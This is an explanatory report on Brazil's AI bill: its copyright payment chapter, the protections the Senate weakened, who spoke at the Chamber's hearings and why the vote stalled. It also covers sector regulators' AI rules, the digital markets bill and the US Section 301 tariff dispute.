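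Artists campaigned hard for the chapter. Zanatta and Rielli recount that the singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright rules, and that the actress Fernanda Torres and the musicians Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Milton Nascimento signed a letter to the senators. The artists wanted credit for their work, fair payment and the right to object. Their best argument is that a model trained on a composer's songs can produce cheap substitutes for them, so the composer loses income to a product made from those songs. An individual songwriter also has little power to bargain with a global company unless the law requires payment.

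News publishers have a similar complaint. Congress's advisory Council on Social Communication debated the bill on 3 August 2026 and discussed paying journalists for material that AI tools use (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Experts and government representatives at the debate wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

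Developers object that a payment duty would be hard to carry out. A model trained on billions of documents keeps no record of how much each contributed to an answer, and many works online have no identifiable owner. Licensing also favours companies that can afford lawyers. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the chapter, arguing that the issue was too complex and needed more analysis, but the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rejected his amendment.

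A levy on AI developers could work even though each work's contribution is hard to measure. Brazilian radio stations already pay for music through a collective body that distributes the money by formula, without measuring what each song earned. The levy would match payments to contributions only roughly, and it would need an honest collecting society.

One harder problem is that copyright law generally applies country by country, and the largest models are trained abroad. The bill tries to reach them by counting the "application" of a system as part of its development, so that a company might owe money for using a foreign-trained model in Brazil. Courts may not accept that reading, in which case the bill would require payment from a Brazilian start-up that trains a model in São Paulo but not from an American company that trained one in Virginia. The EU has tried to address this by stating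 in the AI Act's preamble that developers should follow its copyright rules wherever they train.

The other problem is the reciprocity rule in Article 65. Developers would have to pay only rights holders who live in Brazil or in a country where Brazilians would be paid on equivalent terms. The EU and the United States have no equivalent duty, so developers would owe a Brazilian novelist but not a French or American one. This keeps the money in Brazil, but it makes Brazilian works more expensive to train on than foreign ones. Some developers might leave out Brazilian books and newspapers, and their models would then have less information about Brazil. Rights holders could prevent this by licensing cheaply or for free, which the bill allows, but then they would earn little or nothing.

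### What the Senate weakened

The bill lost several protections between the jurists' draft and the vote. Some of the changes came late, and they mostly favoured business.

| Subject | Earlier text | Text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Safe and supervised" systems | "Safe and reliable" systems, plus innovation and competitiveness |
| Risk classification | Compulsory for every system | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative models |
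| Explanation and human review | Not limited to high-risk systems | High-risk systems only |
| Credit scoring | Named as high-risk | Not named |
| Liability for high-risk systems | Strict, meaning without proof of fault | Existing codes |
| Work | Rules on mass layoffs and on workers' role in impact assessments | Guidelines to be written later |

The earlier purpose comes from Article 1 of the 2023 bill, as translated in Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* (2023). The strict liability rule was still in an April 2024 draft summarised by the American firm Covington & Burling.

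Dropping strict liability matters less for consumers, because the consumer code already protects them, and for people harmed by state agents, because Brazil's Constitution makes the state liable without proof of fault. It matters most for people who are neither customers nor dealing with the state, above all job applicants and employees. They would usually have to rely on the reversed burden of proof in Article 37.

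Gomes also removed the provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments on 28 November 2024, at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. The remaining labour provision, Article 58, directs regulators to work with the Ministry of Labour on guidelines to reduce harm to workers and encourage training and collective bargaining. Dismissed employees could not enforce these guidelines. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have deleted Article 58 on the grounds that the article created too much bureaucracy.

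The bill fell behind the EU on workplace AI. The EU act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and it lets member states go further. Brazilian workers would still have one strong protection, because systems that hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate people remain on the bill's high-risk list. If software selected an employee for dismissal, the employee could demand an explanation and a human review.

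Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation helped the jurists draft the bill, had publicly warned against diluting it, but they supported the final version and concluded that it had kept its main structure of rights and graded risks. They say many companies had wanted a law of general principles with no risk rules, at least in 2021 and 2022. The Senate's text is substantial compared with what those companies wanted, but it gives fewer people an enforceable claim than the jurists' draft did.

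### The most capable models and developers abroad

The bill gives little guidance to the companies that build the most capable models. It defines systemic risk by its effect on "individual and social fundamental rights" and sets no technical threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which a developer can check. In Brazil the developer would assess its own model against a vague definition, and the ANPD could dispute the result.

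Developers of such models in the EU must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 30 of Brazil's bill would require developers to document tests that identify and manage foreseeable risks, as far as is "technically feasible". This is more than most countries in Schwab and colleagues' survey require, but a company could comply with weak tests as long as it recorded them.

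The definition also fits some dangers better than others. Discrimination and disinformation clearly affect fundamental rights. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so a regulator could count that risk, but the text doesn't require developers to look for it. The research exemption excludes from the law models that a company develops and tests but doesn't release.

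Article 42 would require serious incidents to be reported, including those that endanger lives or interrupt critical infrastructure. The duty would take effect only after the regulator sets a deadline and defines what counts as serious.

Checking whether a foreign developer complies would be difficult. The bill does not require foreign developers to name a representative in Brazil, as the EU does for non-EU developers of general-purpose models. It also has no clause like those in the Marco Civil and the LGPD that expressly extend Brazilian law to foreign companies serving Brazilians. The ANPD's audit powers in Article 49 cover high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects, and a general-purpose model may not fall into either group until someone uses it for a particular purpose.

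Other Brazilian rules fill part of this gap. The children's online safety law requires a local representative from any service that minors are likely to use, probably including the popular chatbots. The ANPD can also test products without the company's cooperation, as it did with Grok. Such tests can show whether a chatbot produces illegal images, but not what data the company used, which internal tests it ran or what risks it found and didn't disclose.

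Brazil would depend for that largely on documents that developers write for others. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to request technical documentation, evaluate models itself and fine their developers. Much of what Article 30 requires overlaps with what large developers already have to prepare for Europe, so giving the ANPD a copy would take them little extra work. Article 49 encourages the ANPD to cooperate with foreign authorities, and an agreement with the AI Office might be more useful to it than the power to audit.

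If a developer refused, the ANPD's strongest tool would be to suspend the service in Brazil. That worked with Discord's video feature because the agency could identify one dangerous function and the company could switch it off. Suspending a general-purpose model would also cut off the hospitals, banks and software companies that had built products on it, so the threat would become less credible as more Brazilians relied on the model.

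## The AI bill in Congress: who was heard, and why it stalled

The first AI bill to pass either house of Congress was much less strict than the Senate's later bill. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced Bill 21/2020 in February 2020, and the Chamber passed it by a large majority in September 2021. It set out principles, imposed few duties and left most supervision to existing regulators. Its rapporteur, Luísa Canziani, became chair of the Chamber's committee on the Senate's bill four years later.

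### The Senate starts again

Instead of voting on Bill 21/2020, the Senate set up a commission of jurists in 2022 to write a replacement. Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarized a 2025 seminar in *Informação Técnica*. They report that Deputy Luizianne Lins said the jurists had drawn on the most modern foreign laws, and that the bill still needed to deal with conditions particular to Brazil.

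Lawyers wrote the draft, and researchers later criticized its vocabulary. The bill calls the companies that develop, distribute or use a system "AI agents", but the industry now uses that term for software that acts on its own. Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told the Chamber in September 2025 that the bill's definition of AI was also imprecise. The conflict between the two meanings of "agents" was hard to foresee in 2022, but it shows how quickly a law's terms can become outdated.

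According to a Senado Federal report, the Senate created a temporary AI committee on 15 August 2023 at the request of Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, the bill's author and then president of the Senate. The committee considered all the AI bills together, including the Chamber's own, Bill 21/2020, which became one of several texts under a Senate proposal.

The committee held 12 public hearings, and people could send in questions online or by telephone when it discussed the jurists' report. SEESP's *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, a note from an engineers' union, calls the process broadly participatory and mentions specialists, businesses, unions and civil society groups. ITS Rio was less satisfied. It finished its comments two weeks after the Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented a substitute text on 24 April 2024. Its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) explains that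 the short deadline forced the institute to cover only a few points.

Senators proposed almost 200 amendments, the news site Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The committee planned to vote in July 2024, but its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote. Gomes presented another version on 28 November, and the committee approved it a week later, after the government and the opposition reached a deal. According to Brasil de Fato, the two sides had disagreed over clauses that required AI systems to respect the "integrity of information" and combat disinformation, and Gomes removed some passages to get an agreement. Opponents of Bill 2630 had fought similar language in the Chamber.

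The committee voted without a roll call, as the Senate does when the parties have agreed. The full Senate passed the bill five days later, in a vote TozziniFreire describes as unanimous. The deal and Pacheco both helped a lot to secure that unanimity. In the transcript of the committee's meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the chair thanks him for working personally for a consensus. Pacheco's term as Senate president ended in February 2025, before the Chamber had begun work on the bill.

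### Who spoke in the Chamber

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee with 33 full members in April 2025. The first list of members, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), gave six seats to the Liberal Party of former president Bolsonaro and five to the federation of Lula's Workers' Party and its allies. Canziani became chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the centre-right Progressives, became rapporteur.

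Deputies chose the guests by filing requests. One request named the ANPD, the OECD, a startup association, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and ITS Rio. At the hearings, each guest spoke for up to ten minutes, and each deputy had three minutes for questions.

Eleven of the twelve hearings had outside speakers. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for Data Privacy Brasil, lists 71 speakers by sector. It leaves out Almeida and the researcher Dora Kaufman, who both spoke on 16 September. Adding them gives 73.

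| Sector | Speakers | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 25 | 34% | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the banks' federation |
| Government | 21 | 29% | ANPD, Central Bank, Anatel, ministries |
| Civil society | 14 | 19% | ARTIGO 19, ITS Rio, music and publishing bodies |
| Universities and researchers | 13 | 18% | University of São Paulo, Insper |

Rodrigues and colleagues give slightly different shares because they averaged the percentages from each hearing. Their figure of 15% for academics is probably a mistake, since the four shares then add up to only 97.4%, and the academics' shares at the individual hearings average 17.6%.

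Seven of the business speakers came from American technology companies. The 14 speakers classed as civil society represented very different interests. Five came from copyright organisations, including associations of record companies and book publishers. Data Privacy Brasil, ARTIGO 19 and the children's rights institute Alana had one speaker each. Four hearings had no civil society speaker, including both on infrastructure and the one on competitiveness.

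No trade union appears on the list, so the workers who lost the provisions on mass layoffs had no speaker in the Chamber. The CNI, which had persuaded the Senate to drop those provisions, did have a speaker there.

Rodrigues and colleagues praise the committee for publishing recordings and transcripts but worry that business had too much weight. Business supplied a third of the speakers, which is not a dominant share, and legislators need to hear from the companies that will have to comply. The absence of some groups seems more serious than business's share, because a group with nobody at the hearing can't answer what others say about it.

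### What the speakers asked for

Some speakers brought draft wording. Carneiro and Fernandes also summarised the hearing of 16 September, on AI in public services and critical infrastructure, in another *Informação Técnica*:

- **Renan Gaya**, from the federal government's digital services office, wanted to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory, as it had been before the Senate weakened it. But he also wanted to limit citizens' right to human review in public services to fully automated decisions. If an official made the final decision with the software's help, the citizen would get only an explanation.
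- **Jonathan Goudinho**, from IBM, wanted the law to presume that companies comply if they follow international technical standards. He also objected that a developer could be responsible for an impact assessment that depends on what its customer later does with the model.
- **Marcos Ferrari**, from the telecoms companies' association Conexis, asked the committee to exempt the whole telecoms sector. He argued that software that manages network traffic doesn't affect people's fundamental rights, and that the sector already had plenty of rules.
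- **Dora Kaufman** opposed a strong role for the ANPD, because no central agency could know enough about every industry. She proposed that the regulators elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years, and that ministries cover industries with no regulator.
- **Virgílio Almeida** wanted researchers to have access to samples of the data behind language models used in Brazil.

Kaufman's objection concerns one of the main disputes about the bill. Giving sector agencies final authority would use their expertise, but a chatbot company has no sector agency, and a ministry is less independent of the government than the ANPD. Other speakers at the hearings wanted a new regulator, and others worried about overloading the ANPD.

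Some of the sharpest exchanges were about copyright. Publishers and artists' groups argued that AI developers should pay to train on copyrighted work, while most technology companies said broad licensing in advance was impractical. The companies preferred to let rights holders opt out electronically, and to pay either for what a model produces or through a collective scheme.

### The seminars and the open letter

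Regional seminars began on 10 October. Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil, but at the Fortaleza seminar on 24 November, a municipal workers' federation, a union lawyer and several academics criticised the bill. IBM was the only company on the panel. Júlio Araújo, a linguist at the Federal University of Ceará, wanted impact assessments to report results by race, gender and place, because averages can hide discrimination. Others objected to the water and energy that data centres use.

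André Lucas Fernandes, of the Rights in Network Coalition, urged a quick vote to avoid lobbying in an election year. He also answered the complaint that the bill is too rigid by saying it is more flexible than the European law. His claim is right about checks before sale but less so about impact assessments.

The seminar came too late to shape a report delivered on the committee's schedule. The work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), required Ribeiro to finish his report by 25 November, the day after the Fortaleza meeting, but he published nothing.

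On 10 December the coalition published a letter from 49 organisations, reproduced as Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025). They asked Ribeiro to release his text, allow time to study it and balance the number of speakers from each sector. They complained that the first hearing with outside guests had included one woman, one member of a civil society organisation, and no Black or Indigenous person. Rodrigues and colleagues count two civil society speakers at that hearing because they include the Brazilian Computer Society. Data Privacy Brasil was not an outside observer, since it signed the letter, published the count and had a speaker at the hearing.

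The request for the text was the stronger complaint, because even a more diverse set of speakers would have been commenting on the Senate's bill while deputies negotiated over another version that the public had not seen.

### Hearings compared with open drafting

The Marco Civil consultation drew only a few hundred participants, so the 73 speakers at the Chamber's hearings are not a tiny number by comparison. Companies mostly sent letters to the ministry during the consultation. The hearings improved on this because companies made their case in public and their opponents could watch the recordings.

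Unlike in the consultation, people could take part in the hearings only if a deputy invited them, and the drafters did not answer them. During the consultation, the ministry had publicly reversed its own liability clause. Speakers at the hearings proposed exact wording for the AI bill, but without Ribeiro's text nobody outside the negotiations could tell which proposals he had adopted.

Ribeiro could have put the AI bill online for comment as well as holding hearings, as Alessandro Molon did when he was the Marco Civil's rapporteur in the Chamber. Opening a draft is harder for a rapporteur, who has to bargain with party leaders, than for a government ministry, but Molon faced that difficulty too.

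Openness would not necessarily have sped up the AI bill, since the Marco Civil also stalled in the Chamber until the Snowden disclosures.

### Why the Chamber did not vote

| Planned date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Ribeiro's report | Not published |
| November and December 2025 | Debate and vote in committee | No vote |
| 19 May 2026 | Ribeiro's final opinion | Missed |
| 27 May 2026 | Vote of the full Chamber | Missed |

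Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported on 22 December that the committee had ended the year without voting, although Ribeiro had said it would. He and Motta then agreed on the two dates in May.

One obstacle was the constitutional rule that only the President can introduce bills creating executive bodies, which was the basis for Temer's veto of the first ANPD in 2018. Courts have often applied the rule to bills that give existing bodies new duties too. Because a senator introduced the AI bill, a company that the ANPD punished could argue that the agency's AI powers were invalid, even though the bill only "authorises" the government to set up the supervisory system, the SIA.

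In December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill that creates the SIA and names the ANPD as its coordinator. Because the President proposed this bill, it should remove the objection. But Congress now has to pass two bills that depend on each other. If it passed only the main one, the legal basis for the ANPD's AI powers would still be weak.

The constitutional problem probably explains little of the delay in 2026, since the government had offered a solution five months before the missed dates in May. TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. Some businesses also opposed the text. On 26 May, the day before the planned vote, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill, which was meant to make the rules predictable, could make them less so if the Chamber left it unchanged.

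On 9 June, Motta gave his own reasons for the delay. He said Ribeiro had not finished his report, other bills were blocking the voting agenda, and the Chamber was still talking to the Senate (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

It makes sense for deputies to wait for the Senate's agreement because senators have the final say on the Chamber's changes. Deputies could spend months on a copyright compromise, only for the Senate to reject it in one vote. An early agreement protects their work, but waiting for one lets senators delay the bill in the Chamber without voting.

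Ribeiro's long silence makes it hard to judge how far apart the two houses were. In early June he argued for a "living law" on AI at a conference in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase may mean a short statute that regulators could update, which would be closer to Bill 21/2020 than the Senate's text is, but this is a guess without a published draft.

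Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. American tariff pressure over Brazil's digital rules may have added to lawmakers' caution. The coalition's warning in Fortaleza about an election year proved right, at least about the delay.

Meanwhile, legislators kept proposing new bills. Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* (2026) describes AI as a subject that attracts legislators from across the political spectrum. The law firm Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) summarises two very different bills from February 2026. Bill 704 would direct AI policy toward fighting corruption and reducing inequality. Bill 762 would require companies to have high-impact systems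 certified before they operate in Brazil, which is stricter than the Senate's optional certification.

The Chamber attaches bills on the same subject so that one rapporteur can deal with them all. This prevents contradictory votes, but it also adds to the rapporteur's work. Senado Notícias counted 37 attached proposals in October. Ribeiro had to accept or reject the clauses of each one, and each has a sponsor who may want something in return.

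When the Chamber returned to technology after the election, it passed the digital markets bill. Motta celebrated the vote on 3 December and stressed that the text forbids any interference with content moderation or free expression, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

### What happens in February 2027

A new legislature begins on 1 February 2027, and the AI bill should survive the change. The Chamber shelves some unfinished bills at the end of a four-year term, but not those the Senate has already passed. But the special committee is temporary and ends with the current legislature.

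The Chamber's next president can then create another special committee with a new rapporteur, or bring the bill straight to the full Chamber if deputies vote for urgency. A new committee would take longer, and its rapporteur could discard Ribeiro's unpublished work. An urgency vote would be faster but would leave outsiders little time to read the text. The hearing transcripts remain available either way. The new Congress is more conservative, so it may prefer lighter duties, although conservative senators also voted for the 2024 text.

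### The rules that came first

Several regulators have acted without waiting for the bill. The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates doctors, adopted Resolution 2,454 in February 2026, and it took effect on 26 August. It treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the physician. AI systems may not communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to a patient, and medical institutions that develop or contract for AI must set up internal controls.

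This gives patients a stronger guarantee than the AI bill does, because a doctor must make the decision, whereas the bill lets the patient ask for a person to review it. But the council has authority only over medicine, so when someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain, there is no doctor for the council to discipline.

Anatel, the telecoms regulator, wrote eight principles for AI into its general regulation in April 2025, including fairness, non-discrimination, transparency and respect for fundamental rights. They bind operators that use AI, for example in customer service or fraud detection, but barely cover what a customer can demand after a bad decision. The principles weaken Ferrari's case for exempting telecoms from the AI bill, since Anatel had already decided that AI in the sector could affect people's rights.

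The securities regulator, CVM, created a financial technology division in July 2026 whose tasks include writing guidelines on AI. The change did not yet impose duties on brokers or fund managers.

Sector rules are written by people who know the industry, and they take less time to make than a general statute, but they leave gaps between sectors. None of these three covers employers' use of software to reject job applicants, one of the clearest high-risk uses in the AI bill.

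A consumer bill would fill part of the gap. On 23 June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text by David Soares, a member of the special committee on the AI bill, that merges three earlier proposals. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), companies would have to:

- tell consumers when they are dealing with AI or seeing content it produced
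- explain in plain language what their algorithms are for
- disclose the criteria behind automated decisions, subject to trade secrets
- let consumers appeal and ask for a person to review the decision
- delete a consumer's data from AI training databases on request

The bill gives credit decisions as an example, so the woman whose loan application a São Paulo bank rejected would have a right to human review without first proving that credit scoring is a high-risk use. The deletion right has an exception for information in the credit system, so lenders and credit bureaus would get special treatment, as they did in the LGPD.

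The consumer bill is easier to pass than the AI bill because it creates no new regulatory system and leaves copyright alone. But it protects people only as customers, so it would do nothing for job applicants, employees or people who deal with the police. It still needs the approval of the rest of Congress.

In August the same committee approved another narrow bill, which would apply the Marco Civil's data protection rules to data that AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*, 2026). The LGPD already covers personal data in AI systems, as the ANPD's order against Meta showed, so the practical gain might be the Marco Civil's higher ceiling on fines.

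## Digital markets and US tariffs: regulating under trade pressure

On 3 December 2026, with the AI bill still stuck in committee, the Chamber passed Bill 4675/2025, which would let Cade impose special rules on the largest digital companies. Eight days earlier, the United States had proposed tariffs on Brazilian aircraft and sugar, in a dispute that began partly over how Brazilian courts treat American social media companies. The vote is some evidence on whether a much larger trading partner can stop Brazil from regulating.

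### What the digital markets bill does

Under ordinary competition law, Cade has to build a case that a company abused its position before ordering lasting changes, which is a slow process. The online retailer Mercado Libre complained about Apple's App Store in 2022, but Cade did not approve a settlement until December 2025. In the settlement, Apple agreed to allow other app stores and outside payments on iPhones in Brazil.

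The bill would let Cade act without first proving an abuse. Cade would designate a corporate group as having "systemic relevance" in digital markets, then decide which special obligations it must follow. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a new unit inside Cade would prepare the cases and its existing tribunal would make the final decisions. The rapporteur, Aliel Machado, added an advisory council of academics and NGOs.

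The government's September 2025 version of the bill covered groups with yearly revenue above R$5 billion in Brazil or R$50 billion worldwide. It also required Cade to consider factors such as control of important data and a presence in several connected markets. Andrade (2026) reports in *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* that practically all the big technology companies could meet the criteria the Chamber approved.

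Obligations in the government's version included giving users a way to move their data, explaining how a service ranks results and not favouring the company's own products. Cade could also require a company to make its systems work with those of competitors. The left-wing party Psol tried and failed to stop companies from charging for this, so a small rival might win access but be unable to afford it.

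The bill amends the 2011 competition law, which allows fines of 0.1% to 20% of a company's revenue in the relevant line of business. If Cade can impose fines on that scale for breaching a special obligation, a platform with R$10 billion of such revenue could owe up to R$2 billion, 40 times the R$50 million cap in the LGPD and the AI bill.

### Case by case, or one list for everyone

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) also imposes rules in advance, and Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara aprova projeto dos mercados digitais para regular big techs* (2026) describes the Brazilian model as similar. The two differ mainly in who writes the obligations.

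| Subject | EU Digital Markets Act | Brazil's digital markets bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test for designation | Mostly numerical, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU | Revenue plus Cade's judgment |
| What the designation covers | Particular services from a fixed list, such as search or app stores | The whole corporate group |
| Obligations | The same list for every designated company | Chosen for each group |
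| Start of obligations | Six months after designation | When Cade imposes them |
| Highest fine | 10% of worldwide turnover, 20% for repeat offences | Built on existing competition law |

Suppose an online marketplace puts its own brands at the top of every search. In the EU, the DMA already forbids this for a designated marketplace. In Brazil, Cade would have to designate the group, examine the practice and then order a change. This would take longer, but Cade could allow the practice if it found that shoppers benefited and competitors were not harmed. Germany and Britain, two of the bill's models, also tailor obligations to each company.

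Deputies rejected several attempts to narrow Cade's powers. Bia Kicis, from Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, proposed letting Cade designate a company only after convicting it of an offence, which would have defeated most of the bill's purpose. Another amendment would have given Congress the final say on each designation, exposing every decision to lobbying. A third would have limited Cade to the obligations listed in the text. Because the third failed, Cade can respond to practices that legislators did not foresee, but companies will find it harder to predict what it may require of them.

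The case-by-case design also affects trade politics. The DMA imposes duties by statute, whereas each Cade order would be a new decision against a named company, usually an American one. This would give the US government more occasions to complain, but also give Brazil more chances to slow enforcement without repealing anything.

The ban on interfering with content moderation, which Motta stressed after the vote, addresses the fear that sank Bill 2630. The ban should make it hard for Cade to tell a social network which posts to remove. How it applies to ranking is less clear. If Cade ordered a platform to stop placing its own videos above a competitor's, the platform could argue that choosing what users see is moderation.

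The bill now goes to the Senate, and the Chamber will make the final decision on any changes. Congress's yearly session ends on 22 December, so the vote may well not happen until the new Senate sits in February. Because the government introduced it, the bill avoids the constitutional objection that the AI bill faces.

### The American case

Section 301 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty if it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable", in the words of USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025).

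| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | USTR opens the investigation at President Trump's direction |
| 3 September 2025 | First public hearing |
| 15 and 16 April 2026 | The two governments hold formal consultations |
| 1 June 2026 | USTR finds Brazilian practices actionable and proposes a 25% tariff |
| 15 July 2026 | USTR imposes the tariff, effective 22 July |
| 25 November 2026 | USTR proposes extra tariffs on finished aircraft and some sugar |
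| 14 January 2027 | Planned hearing on the new proposal |

The investigation covered digital trade and payments, lower Brazilian tariffs for Mexico and India, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. USTR (2026) found against Brazil in all six areas.

The digital trade part of the case narrowed over time. In its opening notice, USTR criticized the Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling on platform liability, secret court orders, limits on sending personal data abroad, and Brazil's treatment of foreign payment companies. Its June 2026 findings on digital trade covered only the court orders and the treatment of payment companies. USTR declined for the time being to make findings on the ruling or the data rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). Brazil's general rules for platforms and personal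 data are therefore not formal grounds for the tariff, although USTR left itself room to return to them.

USTR complains that judges secretly ordered X, Meta and Google to remove political content and suspend the accounts of US residents, sometimes worldwide, and forbade the companies to tell the account holders. Judges also punished companies that refused, as when they blocked X in 2024. The video platform Rumble has been suspended since February 2025.

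The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) replies that secrecy protects privacy and criminal investigations. It cites orders against "Company X", whose users had been posting police officers' personal data and threatening their families. It also argues that the same rules apply to Brazilian and foreign companies. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, adds that Brazilian courts have issued such orders against TikTok, Kwai and Telegram, none of which were American-owned at the time.

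Brazil has the better argument on discrimination. USTR has a point about secrecy, because an account holder who doesn't know about an order cannot contest it, and the threats against police officers justify only some of the secret orders. But secrecy is a problem of fair procedure, and a tariff on Brazilian exporters is an odd remedy for it.

The payments complaint concerns Pix, the instant payment system that the Central Bank launched in November 2020. About 175 million people (roughly 91% of adults) use it, and it moves more than R$3 trillion a month, according to The Rio Times (2026). The Central Bank both runs Pix and regulates its competitors. It requires institutions with more than 500,000 accounts to take part and to display Pix at least as prominently as other payment methods.

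Brazil answers that foreign firms can join Pix, that Google Pay was at one point the largest company initiating Pix payments, and that the US Federal Reserve runs its own instant payment system, FedNow. The FedNow comparison answers only part of the complaint, because American banks can choose whether to join. But Pix works largely because participation is compulsory. If some large banks stayed out, the system would be of little use to their customers.

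### Big technology companies, sugar or politics

The November proposal would put an extra 10% on finished aircraft, which USTR had exempted in July, and a fixed duty on sugar above the American import quota. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the measures were "intended to help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Shares in Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, fell about 6% (Vargas, *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets*, 2026).

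The sugar duty would be $0.44 to $0.60 a kilogram, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026). Raw sugar was then trading at about $0.40 a kilogram (18 cents a pound), so the duty would exceed the price of the sugar and probably stop most of this trade.

Brazil's government thinks one aim of the proposed US tariffs is to discourage it from regulating large technology companies. Officials believe these companies don't want any country to set an example by regulating them and are pressing Trump to act, according to *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (Pordeus León, 2026). The government's official statement of 25 November was more specific, naming Pix, digital commerce and Brazil's preferential trade agreements. In it, the government also complained that Washington had promised in August to send terms for a possible trade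 agreement but never did, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026).

There is good evidence that technology companies' interests were part of the case. When Greer opened it, he spoke of "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies" (USTR, 2025). The evidence on the digital markets bill itself comes mostly from outside USTR. In March, after deputies voted to fast-track the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that it would single out mainly American firms (*U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil's Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers*, 2026). In July, members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Greer with concerns about the bill (Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, 2026). But neither the notice that opened the case nor USTR's *Fact Sheet* on the July tariff mentions the digital markets bill or the AI bill.

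Other explanations fit parts of the record at least as well:

- **Ethanol.** American exports to Brazil fell from $761 million in 2018 to $96 million in 2025, and USTR blames a Brazilian tariff that now stands at 18%. The tariff matters, but USTR's own figures show exports growing from $140,000 in 2023 to $53 million in 2024 and $96 million in 2025, while the tariff rose slightly and then stayed put.
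- **Minerals.** Brazil has about 14% of the world's known rare earths, second to China. Its officials think Washington wants an agreement that would weaken China's position. USTR's stated reasons don't include this, so it remains Brazil's inference.
- **Bolsonaro.** In 2025 Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, and 40 points of it were punishment for the prosecution of the former president. The US Supreme Court struck these duties down in February 2026, and the Section 301 tariff partly replaced them, according to The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026).
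- **American tariff policy.** Public Citizen's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* expected the administration to use other Section 301 cases to rebuild the worldwide tariffs that the court had rejected. If so, Brazil would have faced a tariff whatever its internet rules were.

Brazil points out that the United States has had a goods trade surplus with it every year since 2008, so a trade deficit does not plausibly explain the tariffs.

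The strongest clue is that the administration replaced the struck-down duties. This suggests that it wanted a tariff on Brazil and needed a new legal basis for one, which the digital complaints partly supplied. That doesn't make the complaints insincere, since Greer repeated them for a year. But Brazil probably could not have removed the tariff by conceding on digital rules alone.

### Whether the pressure worked

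So far the pressure has not visibly changed Brazil's digital rules. The government introduced the digital markets bill in September 2025, two months after the investigation opened. The Chamber fast-tracked it in March 2026 and passed it after the July tariff and the new November proposal. American pressure did not cause the bill's case-by-case design, because the Ministry of Finance had recommended it in October 2024, after a consultation that drew about 300 contributions from 72 participants.

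Other institutions also kept regulating platforms. The Supreme Court clarified its platform ruling on 17 June 2026, about two weeks after USTR's findings, but kept the core of the ruling. The government's platform decree took effect on 20 July, two days before the tariff. In August the ANPD ordered Discord, an American company, to suspend live video.

The United States had also tried to influence the courts directly. In July 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on Justice Moraes, who oversaw the case against Bolsonaro. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro that September, and the United States lifted the sanctions in December.

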